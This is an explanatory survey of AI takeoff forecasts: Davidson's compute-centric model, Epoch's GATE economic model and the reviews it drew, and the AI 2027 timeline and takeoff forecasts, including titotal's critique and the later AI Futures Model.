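# Successors to Davidson's takeoff model: Epoch's GATE and the AI 2027 forecasts

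## Davidson's 2023 model and his 2025 follow-up

Models of AI takeoff try to estimate when AI will be able to do all the cognitive work that people do, and how long it will take to get there from some lower level of ability. This interval is called takeoff. Modelers choose their own start and end points, so a three-year takeoff in one model may not be equivalent to a three-year takeoff in another.

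Many of these models start from compute, the number of arithmetic steps used to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Physical compute alone is a poor guide to progress because better algorithms get the same performance from fewer operations. Modellers therefore multiply physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms to get effective compute. If algorithms become ten times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, one FLOP in 2025 counts as much as ten in 2020.

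Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" report used comparisons with the brain and other biological systems to estimate how much compute it would take to train AI that could transform the economy. It projected that a developer could afford that much compute around 2050. The forecast left out the possibility that weaker AI systems would speed up work on stronger ones. Tom Davidson included this possibility in his 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

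Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could rearrange their work for it within a year. There must also be enough chips to run all the copies needed. The 20% mark corresponds to AI that could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy. AI can reach this mark before anyone deploys it, and Davidson expects actual deployment to take longer.

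### How the Full Takeoff Model works

The computer model behind the report is the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes the public website where anyone can change its settings; Epoch, a research institute, also wrote the code and ran the simulations. The model repeats one loop at every time step. It begins with the largest training run in the world:

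effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency

Spending and better chips determine the amount of physical compute, and better algorithms multiply it. The resulting effective compute determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. With Davidson's preferred settings, 10³² effective FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ is enough for all of them, and the model interpolates between those points.

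Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, and the tasks AI cannot yet do limit output. If AI takes over half the tasks, people move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice the labour and output at least doubles. A vast supply of AI workers would raise output further, but only to about eight times the starting level, because the human half becomes the bottleneck. In general, Davidson's best guess is that automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³.

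Equipment imposes another limit. Davidson's "wild guess" is that if unlimited AI workers did every cognitive task, but nobody added any machines, the economy would grow about sixfold and hardware research would speed up about a hundredfold. In software research, the equivalent limit is the compute available for experiments.

The extra research yields better chips and algorithms, and the extra output pays for bigger training runs. Both raise effective compute, so AI takes on more tasks and the next round goes faster. Davidson's estimates suggest how much this feedback matters. A simple calculation without automation has takeoff lasting about eight years. The full model, which includes more frictions, gives about 12 years without automation and about five with it.

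### Returns to research

How much progress does a given amount of research buy? Davidson borrows a law from the economics of growth, which the full *Takeoff speeds report* puts this way: each time cumulative research inputs double, the output doubles r times. As a formula:

growth rate of output = r × growth rate of cumulative research input

For hardware, the output is FLOP per dollar. From 2006 to 2022, cumulative spending on chip research grew by 5.4% a year, while the computing power per dollar of graphics processors, the chips that train most AI, grew by 28% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives r = 5.2. For software, Davidson chooses r = 1.25, based on much weaker data. The input figures rely on counts of people writing machine-learning papers. For output, Davidson assumes that algorithms for training highly capable AI double in efficiency only every 2.5 years, though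 most measurements in particular fields showed a doubling every one to two years. A faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

The value r = 1 matters most when compute is fixed and AI does all the research. Doubling the efficiency of the software then doubles the research workforce, since the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling of efficiency also takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before it. Leave aside the losses that come from many researchers working in parallel, and let the first doubling take 12 months:

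- With r = 2, the next doubling needs about 1.4 times the effort, and twice the workforce supplies it. It takes 8.5 months, and the one after that takes six.
- With r = 1, effort and workforce both double, and every doubling takes 12 months.
- With r = 0.5, the effort quadruples while the workforce only doubles. The next doubling takes 24 months, then 48.

When AI improves its own software at fixed compute, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and dwindles if it is below. The accelerating case is called a software intelligence explosion. In the Full Takeoff Model, chips and spending grow too, so AI progress can speed up even when software returns are poor.

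### Inputs and results

The length of takeoff depends most on two uncertain numbers. One is the training requirement, the compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's central estimate is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times Cotra's median of 10³⁵, because doing every task requires more capable AI than transforming the economy does. The largest publicly known training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

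The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of tasks than AI that can do 20%. Davidson's best guess, based on thin evidence, is 10⁴, with anything from 10 to 10⁸ plausible. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests about 10⁵. The correlation between brain size and IQ in people suggests about 10², but that comparison treats intelligence as a single scale. AI is far better at some tasks than at others, which ought to widen the gap. The difficulty of partly automating a job could narrow it, because AI that can usefully take over a fifth of someone's work may be close to being able to take over all of it.

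With these central values, full automation arrives in 2044, or about five years earlier if AI systems can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with random settings, and their median date was 2043. Epoch reports 2045 from another run. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the original prediction at 2040 and adds that newer data bring it to the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Around 2040" is a fair summary of the 2023 results, but one simulation in ten had full automation before 2030, and one in five had it after 2070 or not at all.

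Davidson adjusted the simulated takeoff lengths by judgement, to allow for sudden jumps in ability and for delays that the model ignores. The resulting odds appear in a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, and assume that full automation comes by 2100:

| Time from 20% to 100% of tasks | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
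| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

Takeoff is slower in AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI, than in the whole economy, even though Davidson expects AI to master AI R&D sooner. This is because takeoff in AI R&D is measured from an earlier point, when AI is giving researchers less help. The economy-wide measurement starts when AI can do 20% of all tasks. By then, AI may already do 40% of the tasks in AI R&D, which would make research about 1.8 times as fast.

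The training requirement also considerably affects the length of takeoff. If it were about 10³¹ FLOP, Davidson would put 70% on a takeoff of under three years. The gap cannot be larger than the increase in training compute still needed, and developers could cover much of it by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one training run.

If the training requirement stays the same, a slower takeoff goes with earlier full automation. A wide gap means that AI can automate 20% of tasks early and has longer to help automate the rest. In Davidson's experiments with the model, shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three years.

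The model's treatment of investment is the weakness that matters most for later models. Davidson assumes that companies and governments "wake up" to the value of AI once it can automate about 6% of tasks. After that, human inputs grow by about 17% a year in hardware research and 25% in software research. World spending on compute doubles about every three years, and the share of it that goes into the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a ceiling. Davidson calls the growth rates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", including data on arms production in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a chip factory. Investment in the model doesn't depend on whether training runs are profitable. If AI companies failed to capture much of the value they created, real investors would hold back, but the simulated spending would still rise. Epoch's later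 model, GATE, calculates how much the economy invests instead of assuming it.

The model also leaves out training data as a separate input, delays in putting AI to work, and delays in moving people to new jobs. Davidson expected such frictions to make takeoff about 30% longer in general.

### Software alone: the 2025 paper

The Full Takeoff Model combines software, chips and spending, so it is hard to see how far software alone could go. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) address this narrower question. Their simulation begins when AI has fully automated AI R&D at a company, and it holds compute fixed from then on. They define full automation generously, as replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are as able as the human. Each system also thinks 30 times as fast, so cognitive labour immediately rises 900-fold.

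Research speeds up by much less than 900-fold because the many researchers working at once get in each other's way and share the same compute for experiments. The paper's equations give labour and experiment compute equal weight, and with those weights the 900-fold increase makes software progress about 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers suggested a speed-up of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of eight, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

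After that first jump, the time each doubling of software takes follows a rule much like the one in the example above:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p, with a median of 0.3, measures how much the pace of progress responds to extra labour after accounting for both bottlenecks. Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, but a low p makes the change gradual. At the median r of 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Davidson and Houlden also lower r a little with every doubling, so that it reaches zero when software hits its limits. In the median case, progress therefore speeds up at first, then starts to slow after training efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

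The figure of 1.2 is the end of a chain of adjustments. It starts from Epoch's estimate for image-recognition software.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate from training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable, as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
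| Researchers get no larger machines to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI R&D is fully automated | 1.2 |

The range around this estimate runs from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at all. A single step in the chain can change whether it does. Without the doubling for greater capability, and with everything else the same, r would be about 0.6. An appendix that counts only efficiency gains puts r at 1 to 2, but it leaves out the three downward steps at the end of the table. The 2023 figure of 1.25 is close to the new estimate but doesn't independently support it, because it counted only savings in training compute.

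Davidson and Houlden express their results in years of total AI progress at recent rates. They attribute half of that progress to software and half to compute. For scale, about three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

| AI progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

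The 60% estimate depends less on r than one might expect, because an eightfold speed-up that held steady for a year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of total progress. Ten years of progress in that time would require software progress to keep accelerating and the limits of software to be far away.

Those limits are the least well-supported part of the paper. Davidson and Houlden put them 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the software that first automates AI R&D, based on a guess about how much more efficiently a machine could learn than a human brain. In a comment on the LessWrong posting of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of the two agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider and that very dramatic explosions deserve more weight. The chance of ten years' progress in one year also rises, to 32%, in a variant of the simulation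 where AI takes over research gradually. That variant uses higher values for r and the limits to match its earlier start.

The 2025 model's equations let enough extra labour make up for any shortage of experiments, whereas in the 2023 model a fixed stock of equipment or compute eventually caps the pace of research. If the 2023 model is closer to the truth on this point, the explosion would fizzle out sooner than the 2025 model predicts. But Davidson and Houlden regard their assumption of a fixed compute supply as conservative, because real companies would probably keep buying chips in the meantime.

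## Epoch's GATE: an economy that chooses how much to invest in AI

Davidson had to guess how much companies and governments would spend on AI. In March 2025 Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates this spending instead of taking it as an input. The technical paper *GATE* (2025) sets out the equations, and Epoch put a version of the model online that anyone can run with their own settings.

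The model links three modules in a loop. Investment in chips and research yields effective compute, which automates tasks, and automation raises the output that pays for further investment.

### From chips to automated work

In the AI development module, money can buy more chips, research into better chips, or research into better algorithms. A better algorithm makes every existing chip more useful, but a better chip design only helps with later purchases. About 30% of the chip stock wears out each year. Expanding the stock quickly is expensive because chip factories and their equipment take years to build. With the default settings, chips cost about a third more than list price if the year's purchases equal 10% of the existing stock, and ten times list price if they equal the whole stock.

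The automation module keeps Davidson's central assumption that effective compute determines the share of tasks AI can do. GATE's tasks include physical work, so full automation covers more work than in Davidson's model. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. Its share begins to rise at about 3 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP, grows by about 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase, and reaches 100% at about 3 × 10³⁶. The effective FLOP gap, which Davidson measures from 20% of tasks to 100%, is a factor of about 200,000 in GATE, compared with Davidson's best guess of 10,000.

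Using more compute to run a model can also make up for a smaller training run. In GATE, running a model with 100 times as much compute on a task is worth making its training run 10 times larger, and the benefit is capped at the equivalent of a training run about 300 times larger. Full automation therefore requires a training run of about 10³⁴ effective FLOP, roughly 200 million times the largest run at the start of 2025.

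The amount of work AI does also depends on how much compute is left to run it. Epoch counts "digital workers" by dividing the compute available for a task by the compute needed to match one person for a year. That requirement ranges from 10¹⁵ FLOP for the easiest tasks, based on software that recognises written characters, to 10²⁴ FLOP for the hardest, based on estimates of the computation in a human brain. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training AI, performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, so one digital worker on the hardest tasks would need about 30 of these chips until software improved.

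The economy module combines people and digital workers into one quantity of labour, and adds ordinary capital such as buildings and machines:

output = A × labour^0.65 × capital^0.35

A is a constant for the general level of technology. As in Davidson's model, the tasks that AI cannot do limit output. Suppose that AI does half of all tasks in unlimited quantity and all workers move to the other half. Effective labour rises to about six times its all-human level, and output roughly triples if capital stays the same. If users instead select the opposite extreme, in which displaced workers never find another task, output only doubles.

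### The planner

An imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, runs this economy. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides compute between training AI and running it. The aim is to maximise the long-run welfare of a typical household. A year in which each person consumes c contributes

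(c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η), with η = 1.45

and the planner discounts later years by 5% a year, less an adjustment for population growth. The value of η means that when people's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth only 37% as much to them. Both settings discourage investment, because its benefits come later and go to richer people. Epoch's program finds the best plan numerically, starting from a guess for every year's choices and adjusting them until welfare stops rising.

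GATE's planner invests in AI from the first year, before AI has proved its value, if the eventual gain outweighs the lost consumption. In the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, AI takes over research tasks directly, but Epoch dropped this from GATE. Although the AI Futures Project describes both models as dividing AI research into tasks that AI gradually automates, research in GATE is driven by spending, and AI speeds it up only by growing the economy that funds it. Because the productivity term A stays constant in GATE, AI also never makes discoveries that raise productivity in the rest of the economy.

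### What research money buys

The law for hardware research is:

growth of hardware efficiency = θ × I^λ × H^(−φ)

I is annual research spending in dollars, and H is hardware efficiency, measured in FLOP per year per dollar. The exponent λ sets how much extra spending helps, φ sets how much harder progress gets as chips improve, and θ scales the result to match current growth. With the defaults:

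0.192 × (10¹¹)^0.14 × (10¹⁸)^(−0.0769) = 0.192 × 34.7 × 0.0413 ≈ 0.275

Hardware efficiency therefore grows by 27.5% a year. Doubling research spending multiplies that rate by 2^0.14, or about 1.10, which raises it only to 30.3%. Each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 5%, so spending must rise by 46% to keep the rate constant.

The returns to research, r, equal λ divided by φ. Epoch started from Davidson's estimate of 5.2 for hardware. A study of the chess program Stockfish suggested a λ of about 0.4 for research labour, so Epoch set φ at 0.4/5.2, or 0.0769. It then multiplied λ by 0.35, assuming that research labour grows less than proportionally with spending, which lowered λ to 0.14 and r to about 1.8. The same adjustment lowers software returns from 1.25 to 0.44.

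The model's online documentation, however, lists the undiscounted returns, 5.2 and 1.25, next to the discounted λ of 0.14. These values are consistent only if φ is much smaller than in the paper, which would make research far more productive in the long run. The paper's θ for hardware matches the larger φ, so 1.8 is the better reading of the paper, but the online model may behave differently. This matters because Epoch counts research returns among the model's most influential settings.

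These are the other main defaults:

| Setting | Default | Range offered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute for full automation | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ | Cotra's biological comparisons |
| Effective FLOP gap, as a share of the distance from 2025's largest run to full automation (in powers of ten) | 55% | 40% to 80% | Guesses about what a decade of growth in compute would automate |
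| Tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% | Share of world output spent on computing |
| Cap on software efficiency | 10⁴ times the 2025 level | 50 to 10⁸ | Past progress and other rough comparisons |
| Cap on hardware efficiency | 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar | 10²¹ to 10²⁵ | Energy limits of current chip technology |
| Task substitution (more negative means tighter bottlenecks) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Economists' estimates for whole economies |

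The paper's table of software settings lists λ as 0.0625, with a range that starts at 0.14. These two numbers are probably swapped, because the paper's text and the documentation both give λ as 0.14, and only 0.14 reproduces the paper's θ for software. The paper also gives the software cap as 10⁴ in one place and 10⁵ in another; the documentation gives 10⁴.

Software progress slows as it approaches the cap and, other things equal, has lost half its speed after a hundredfold improvement. Training compute has to grow about 200-million-fold for full automation, and software can supply a factor of at most 10,000. Physical compute must supply the remaining factor of about 20,000, so better algorithms alone cannot take GATE's economy from 2025 to full automation.

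### Results with the default settings

The AI Futures Project reports that GATE reaches full automation in 2034 with its median settings. Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), reports economic growth of 2 to 20 times the usual 3% during automation, or about 6% to 60% a year. Even with conservative settings, the world economy in the model can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

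In GATE, growth accelerates well before full automation. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that it can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho, two of the model's developers, had expected the tasks left to people to limit growth more. In the default run, world output grows by 23% in 2027.

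The planner immediately invests 20% of world output in AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which the launch post calls unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho give 24%, or about $25 trillion in 2025.

Perfect foresight explains much of this. The planner knows that AI will eventually do every task and how much compute each step will take. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so full automation would be worth enough each year to justify huge spending up front to reach it sooner. The planner also counts every benefit to society, whereas a real AI company captures only some of them. The simulation starts with a realistic stock of chips, but the planner's first decisions don't have to match what investors were actually spending.

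Epoch offers two options that make investment more cautious. One makes the planner uncertain about how far automation can go. For example, the planner might see a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it will do them all. Once AI passes 30%, the planner knows that full automation is possible and invests accordingly. The other option, the "R&D wedge", represents research benefits that spill over to competitors and the public. It makes research look less productive to the planner, who therefore spends less on it.

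Potlogea and Ho found that the wedge barely changed investment in 2025. That makes sense if most early investment goes into chips, since the wedge applies only to research. Adding the uncertainty described above lowered AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. With both options on and displaced workers unable to change tasks, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and became explosive around full automation.

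### Objections from both sides

Epoch published reviews of the paper from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Ben Golub, an economist. In *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt credits the model with a better account of how AI earns money and how that money pays for chip factories. But he says it makes "fatal assumptions" that amount to ignoring AI that is faster or more capable than people. He found even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median takeoff.

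Under GATE's research law, matching Davidson and Houlden's eightfold speed-up in software research at the 2025 level of efficiency would take nearly three million times the initial annual spending of $5 billion, or about 130 times world output in 2024. Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE cannot produce a software intelligence explosion in the usual sense, because very fast software progress would require the whole economy to grow by about 1,000% a year.

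Golub was more favourable in his review, which Epoch AI posted, and thought the paper could appear in a leading economics journal. He particularly liked that it treats better algorithms and better chips differently. His main criticism concerns the fixed number that sets how well tasks substitute for one another. AI might start by doing routine work for experienced staff and later supervise or replace them, and such a change could alter the model's main results. Golub also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies, and the paper to explain more clearly why larger AI models should need less compute per task when they usually cost more to run. He questioned whether companies underinvest in AI research, since they also ignore the risks it creates for everyone else.

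The near-term growth figures drew the sharpest response. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) put the chance of 20% world growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that such growth would have to extend well beyond office work, to jobs like cleaning and mining ore by hand. He argued that even if AI could do all remote work tomorrow, there would be too little time to build the machines for everything else. Even with the most pessimistic settings the website allowed, Benzell still got 10% growth in 2030.

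Benzell also objected to having one planner decide how much the world saves. Automation would shift income from workers to the owners of capital, who may save at a different rate, and governments can change national saving by running deficits. He would rather let users set the saving rate. He also doubted that a single number could describe how well every pair of jobs, such as trimming hedges and driving buses, substitute for each other. Still, both economists thought the model was useful for getting technologists and economists to argue about the same assumptions.

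Epoch replies that GATE's output is qualitative. The documentation says the results are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They infer from the model that large accelerations in growth happen more easily than they had thought, even with extra bottlenecks. But every option they tested keeps the assumption that enough compute will automate every task, including physical work, without any need to build robots. Their result therefore shows that growth accelerates easily if that assumption holds.

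### Projected and actual spending

GATE's investment figures are the easiest to check, because the default run begins in 2025.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI investment in 2025, default settings | about $25 trillion |
| The same, with uncertainty and the R&D wedge | about $16 trillion |
| Spending by major AI companies in 2024 | about $200 billion |
| Revenue of frontier AI companies, late 2025 | about $20 billion a year |

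The 2024 figure is the estimate Epoch used to set the model's starting point. Investment would have had to rise 125-fold in a year to match the default run, or about 80-fold with the two options switched on. The $500 billion that Potlogea and Ho cite for commitments such as OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project is 2% of the default figure. The revenue estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, which put revenue growth at about fourfold a year. At that pace, annual revenue would reach $25 trillion around the end of 2030.

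GATE's projection of 23% growth in 2027 cannot be checked yet. Growth at that rate would add more than $25 trillion to world output in a single year, compared with a little over $3 trillion at the usual 3%. The model holds general technology constant, so it gives no separate forecast for productivity outside automation. Growth below 23% would not by itself disprove GATE's link between compute and automation, because the projection assumes trillions of dollars of investment that never took place.

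The investment gap is more damaging, because investment is Epoch's main addition to Davidson's approach. Potlogea and Ho see the gap partly as a sign that the world is investing too little in AI. They also suggest that investors may see flaws in the model, or may expect regulation, heavy taxes or high costs for automating physical work. The gap doesn't establish which explanation is right, because the model's planner is certain from the start that enough compute will automate everything, while real investors have to bet on it.

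## AI 2027's forecasts of April 2025 and the model that replaced them in December

Davidson and Epoch both predict what AI will be able to do from the effective compute used to train it. The AI Futures Project started instead from how well existing AI systems did on coding tasks, and it modelled one leading AI company rather than the world economy. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over AI research during 2027.

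Two forecasts accompanied the story. The first estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder (SC), an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, faster and more cheaply. The second estimates how long it would then take to reach artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

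The research organisation METR tests AI systems on software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same work. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the AI completes at a set success rate. If an AI succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take people an hour, its 80% time horizon is one hour. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months since 2024, though the faster figure was based on few data points.

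Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, extended this trend to the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need. They started with a doubling time of 4.5 months and the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes. The required horizon was much less certain. Jurkovic put it at six weeks. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work timed against the best engineers, but he put the equivalent on METR's tasks at 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

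The shape of the curve matters as well. Growth is exponential if every doubling takes the same time, and superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland gave each of these a 45% chance and left 10% for growth that slows down. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Going from 15 minutes to 10 years, at 2,000 working hours a year, requires about 16.3 doublings:

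- exponential: 16.3 × 4.5 ≈ 73 months
- superexponential: 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) / 0.1 ≈ 37 months

Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release. They also shortened the total to account for AI speeding up research along the way. Their second method, benchmarks and gaps, estimates when AI will match the best humans on a set of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work.

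| Arrival of SC: median and 80% range | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch, a forecasting firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

So 2027 was one of the likeliest single years in the models, but every forecaster's overall median was later.

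### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, and that the company's compute then stops growing. Two milestones come before ASI. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and more cheaply. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is twice as far above the company's best human researcher, on a logarithmic scale, as that person is above the company's median researcher.

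For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long the company's human researchers would need without AI help. They then divide that time by AI R&D uplift (which they call the progress multiplier), or how many times faster AI software research goes because of AI.

| Milestone | Uplift | Human-only time to the next milestone | Model median | 80% range | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
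| SC | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) | none | March 2027 |
| SAR | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000 | none | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate the 19 years between SAR and SIAR from the earlier stages. They suppose that it takes 10 years of research at the 2025 pace to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and another five to reach an SAR. The second stage therefore multiplies the total by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The gap from SAR to SIAR is twice as large, so it multiplies the total by 1.5 twice, to about 34 years, which is 19 more. If the stage from median researcher to SAR took 10 years instead of five, the step to SIAR would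 take 60.

During those 19 human-only years, uplift rises exponentially from 25 to 250. After p years' worth of progress it is 25 × 10^(p/19), and adding up the calendar time gives:

19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10 ≈ 0.30 years, or about 3.6 months

Kokotajlo and Lifland write that uplift rises "over time", which probably means with progress rather than with calendar time. If uplift rose with calendar time, the step would take only 2.3 months (0.19 years), but their simulation gives 0.3 years. The progress-based formula also reproduces their figure of 0.16 years for the step from SIAR to ASI.

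The uplift estimates rely on small surveys and guesses. A superhuman coder might write code 100 times as fast, but experiments would still take time to run, so Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on an uplift of five. For the SAR, they extrapolated from informal polls to estimate that researchers working 30 times as fast with the same chips would make research seven times as fast. They multiplied by three for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, then roughly halved the result because copies of one AI share blind spots. That gave 26, and a survey of five people at AI companies led to 24. A more detailed list of possible speed-ups gave 417, which they rejected as too high. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of eight for a workforce of the same size and speed but only as able as the existing staff.

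Kokotajlo and Lifland's central case also implies higher returns to software research, with an r of about 4 compared with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. They argue that measuring how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results misses abilities that the old algorithms could never have reached. Davidson doubles r to allow for this, but they argue that the adjustment is too small.

The three steps' medians add up to about nine months, but the model's median time from SC to ASI is about a year, because a long delay at any step pushes back everything after it. In the scenario, ASI arrives four months before the model's median. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the takeoff forecast helped space the milestones in the story. Otherwise, the forecasts mainly explained the authors' reasoning, since moving the scenario's dates would have meant a lot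 of rewriting. He also called the human-only times the weakest part of the method, because it is hard even to know how to ask people about them.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast. One of the main targets was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, then infinitely many doublings take only

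4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. titotal also showed that very different curves fit METR's few data points, and that the model fitted the past badly when run backwards. titotal argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little theory or data behind it.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded several of these points. The poor fit to the past was largely due to a bug in how the code raised uplift from about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 at the superhuman coder (SC). For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of the two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the amounts above 1, which gives an uplift of 1.87. When run backwards, the faulty code produced uplifts below 1, which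 would mean that AI had once slowed research down. Fixing the bug moved the median for SC back by nine months. The fix would hardly change the takeoff calculation above, because uplift there is so far above 1 that both methods give about 3.6 months.

The group also agreed that the research benchmark added little to the second method, and that a widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* trend didn't come from the model. It then fixed the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few it had found itself. These fixes moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500 but rejected the view that the model was too weak to be useful, arguing that people must plan for AI somehow and that the alternative is intuition alone.

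It also defended the assumption of superexponential growth, and said that assumption should have received a probability above 45%. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth can't reach in finite time. Long tasks also draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a 1,000-year task should need to learn little more to do a 2,000-year one. As for starting horizons of nanoseconds, a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the difficulty of doubling the horizon depends on what the AI can already do.

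That last reply works, but the first argument depends on what a time horizon measures. If it measures how long people take, an AI that can do everything people can do has an infinite horizon. If it is meant to measure how hard a task is in itself, there may always be harder tasks. Even on the first reading, it follows only that the curve must steepen at some point. Lifland's intuition was that the curve would steepen mainly at horizons of weeks to months, so his simple formula steepened too early. When the interviewer on AXRP suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and get a date of 2045, Lifland called this an unavoidable problem until forecasters agree on a better trend.

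### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. Like the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, it ties ability to effective compute, but it doesn't use comparisons with the brain to set how much is needed. The group thinks those comparisons have a surprisingly good record, and GATE's date of 2034 isn't far from its own forecasts. But it considers trends in measured performance better evidence now that AI can do long coding tasks. This approach also depends on an uncertain number, the time horizon AI needs to automate coding. Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed.

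The simulation has three stages:

- **Automating coding.** The model extends the time-horizon trend until it reaches an Automated Coder (AC), which can replace a company's whole coding staff. This is easier than an SC, which has to match 30 copies of every coder, each as good as the best and working 30 times as fast.
- **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with an SAR, which in the new model only has to match the taste of the best human researcher.
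- **Self-improvement.** AI then does all the research and keeps improving itself, up to the limits of what software can achieve.

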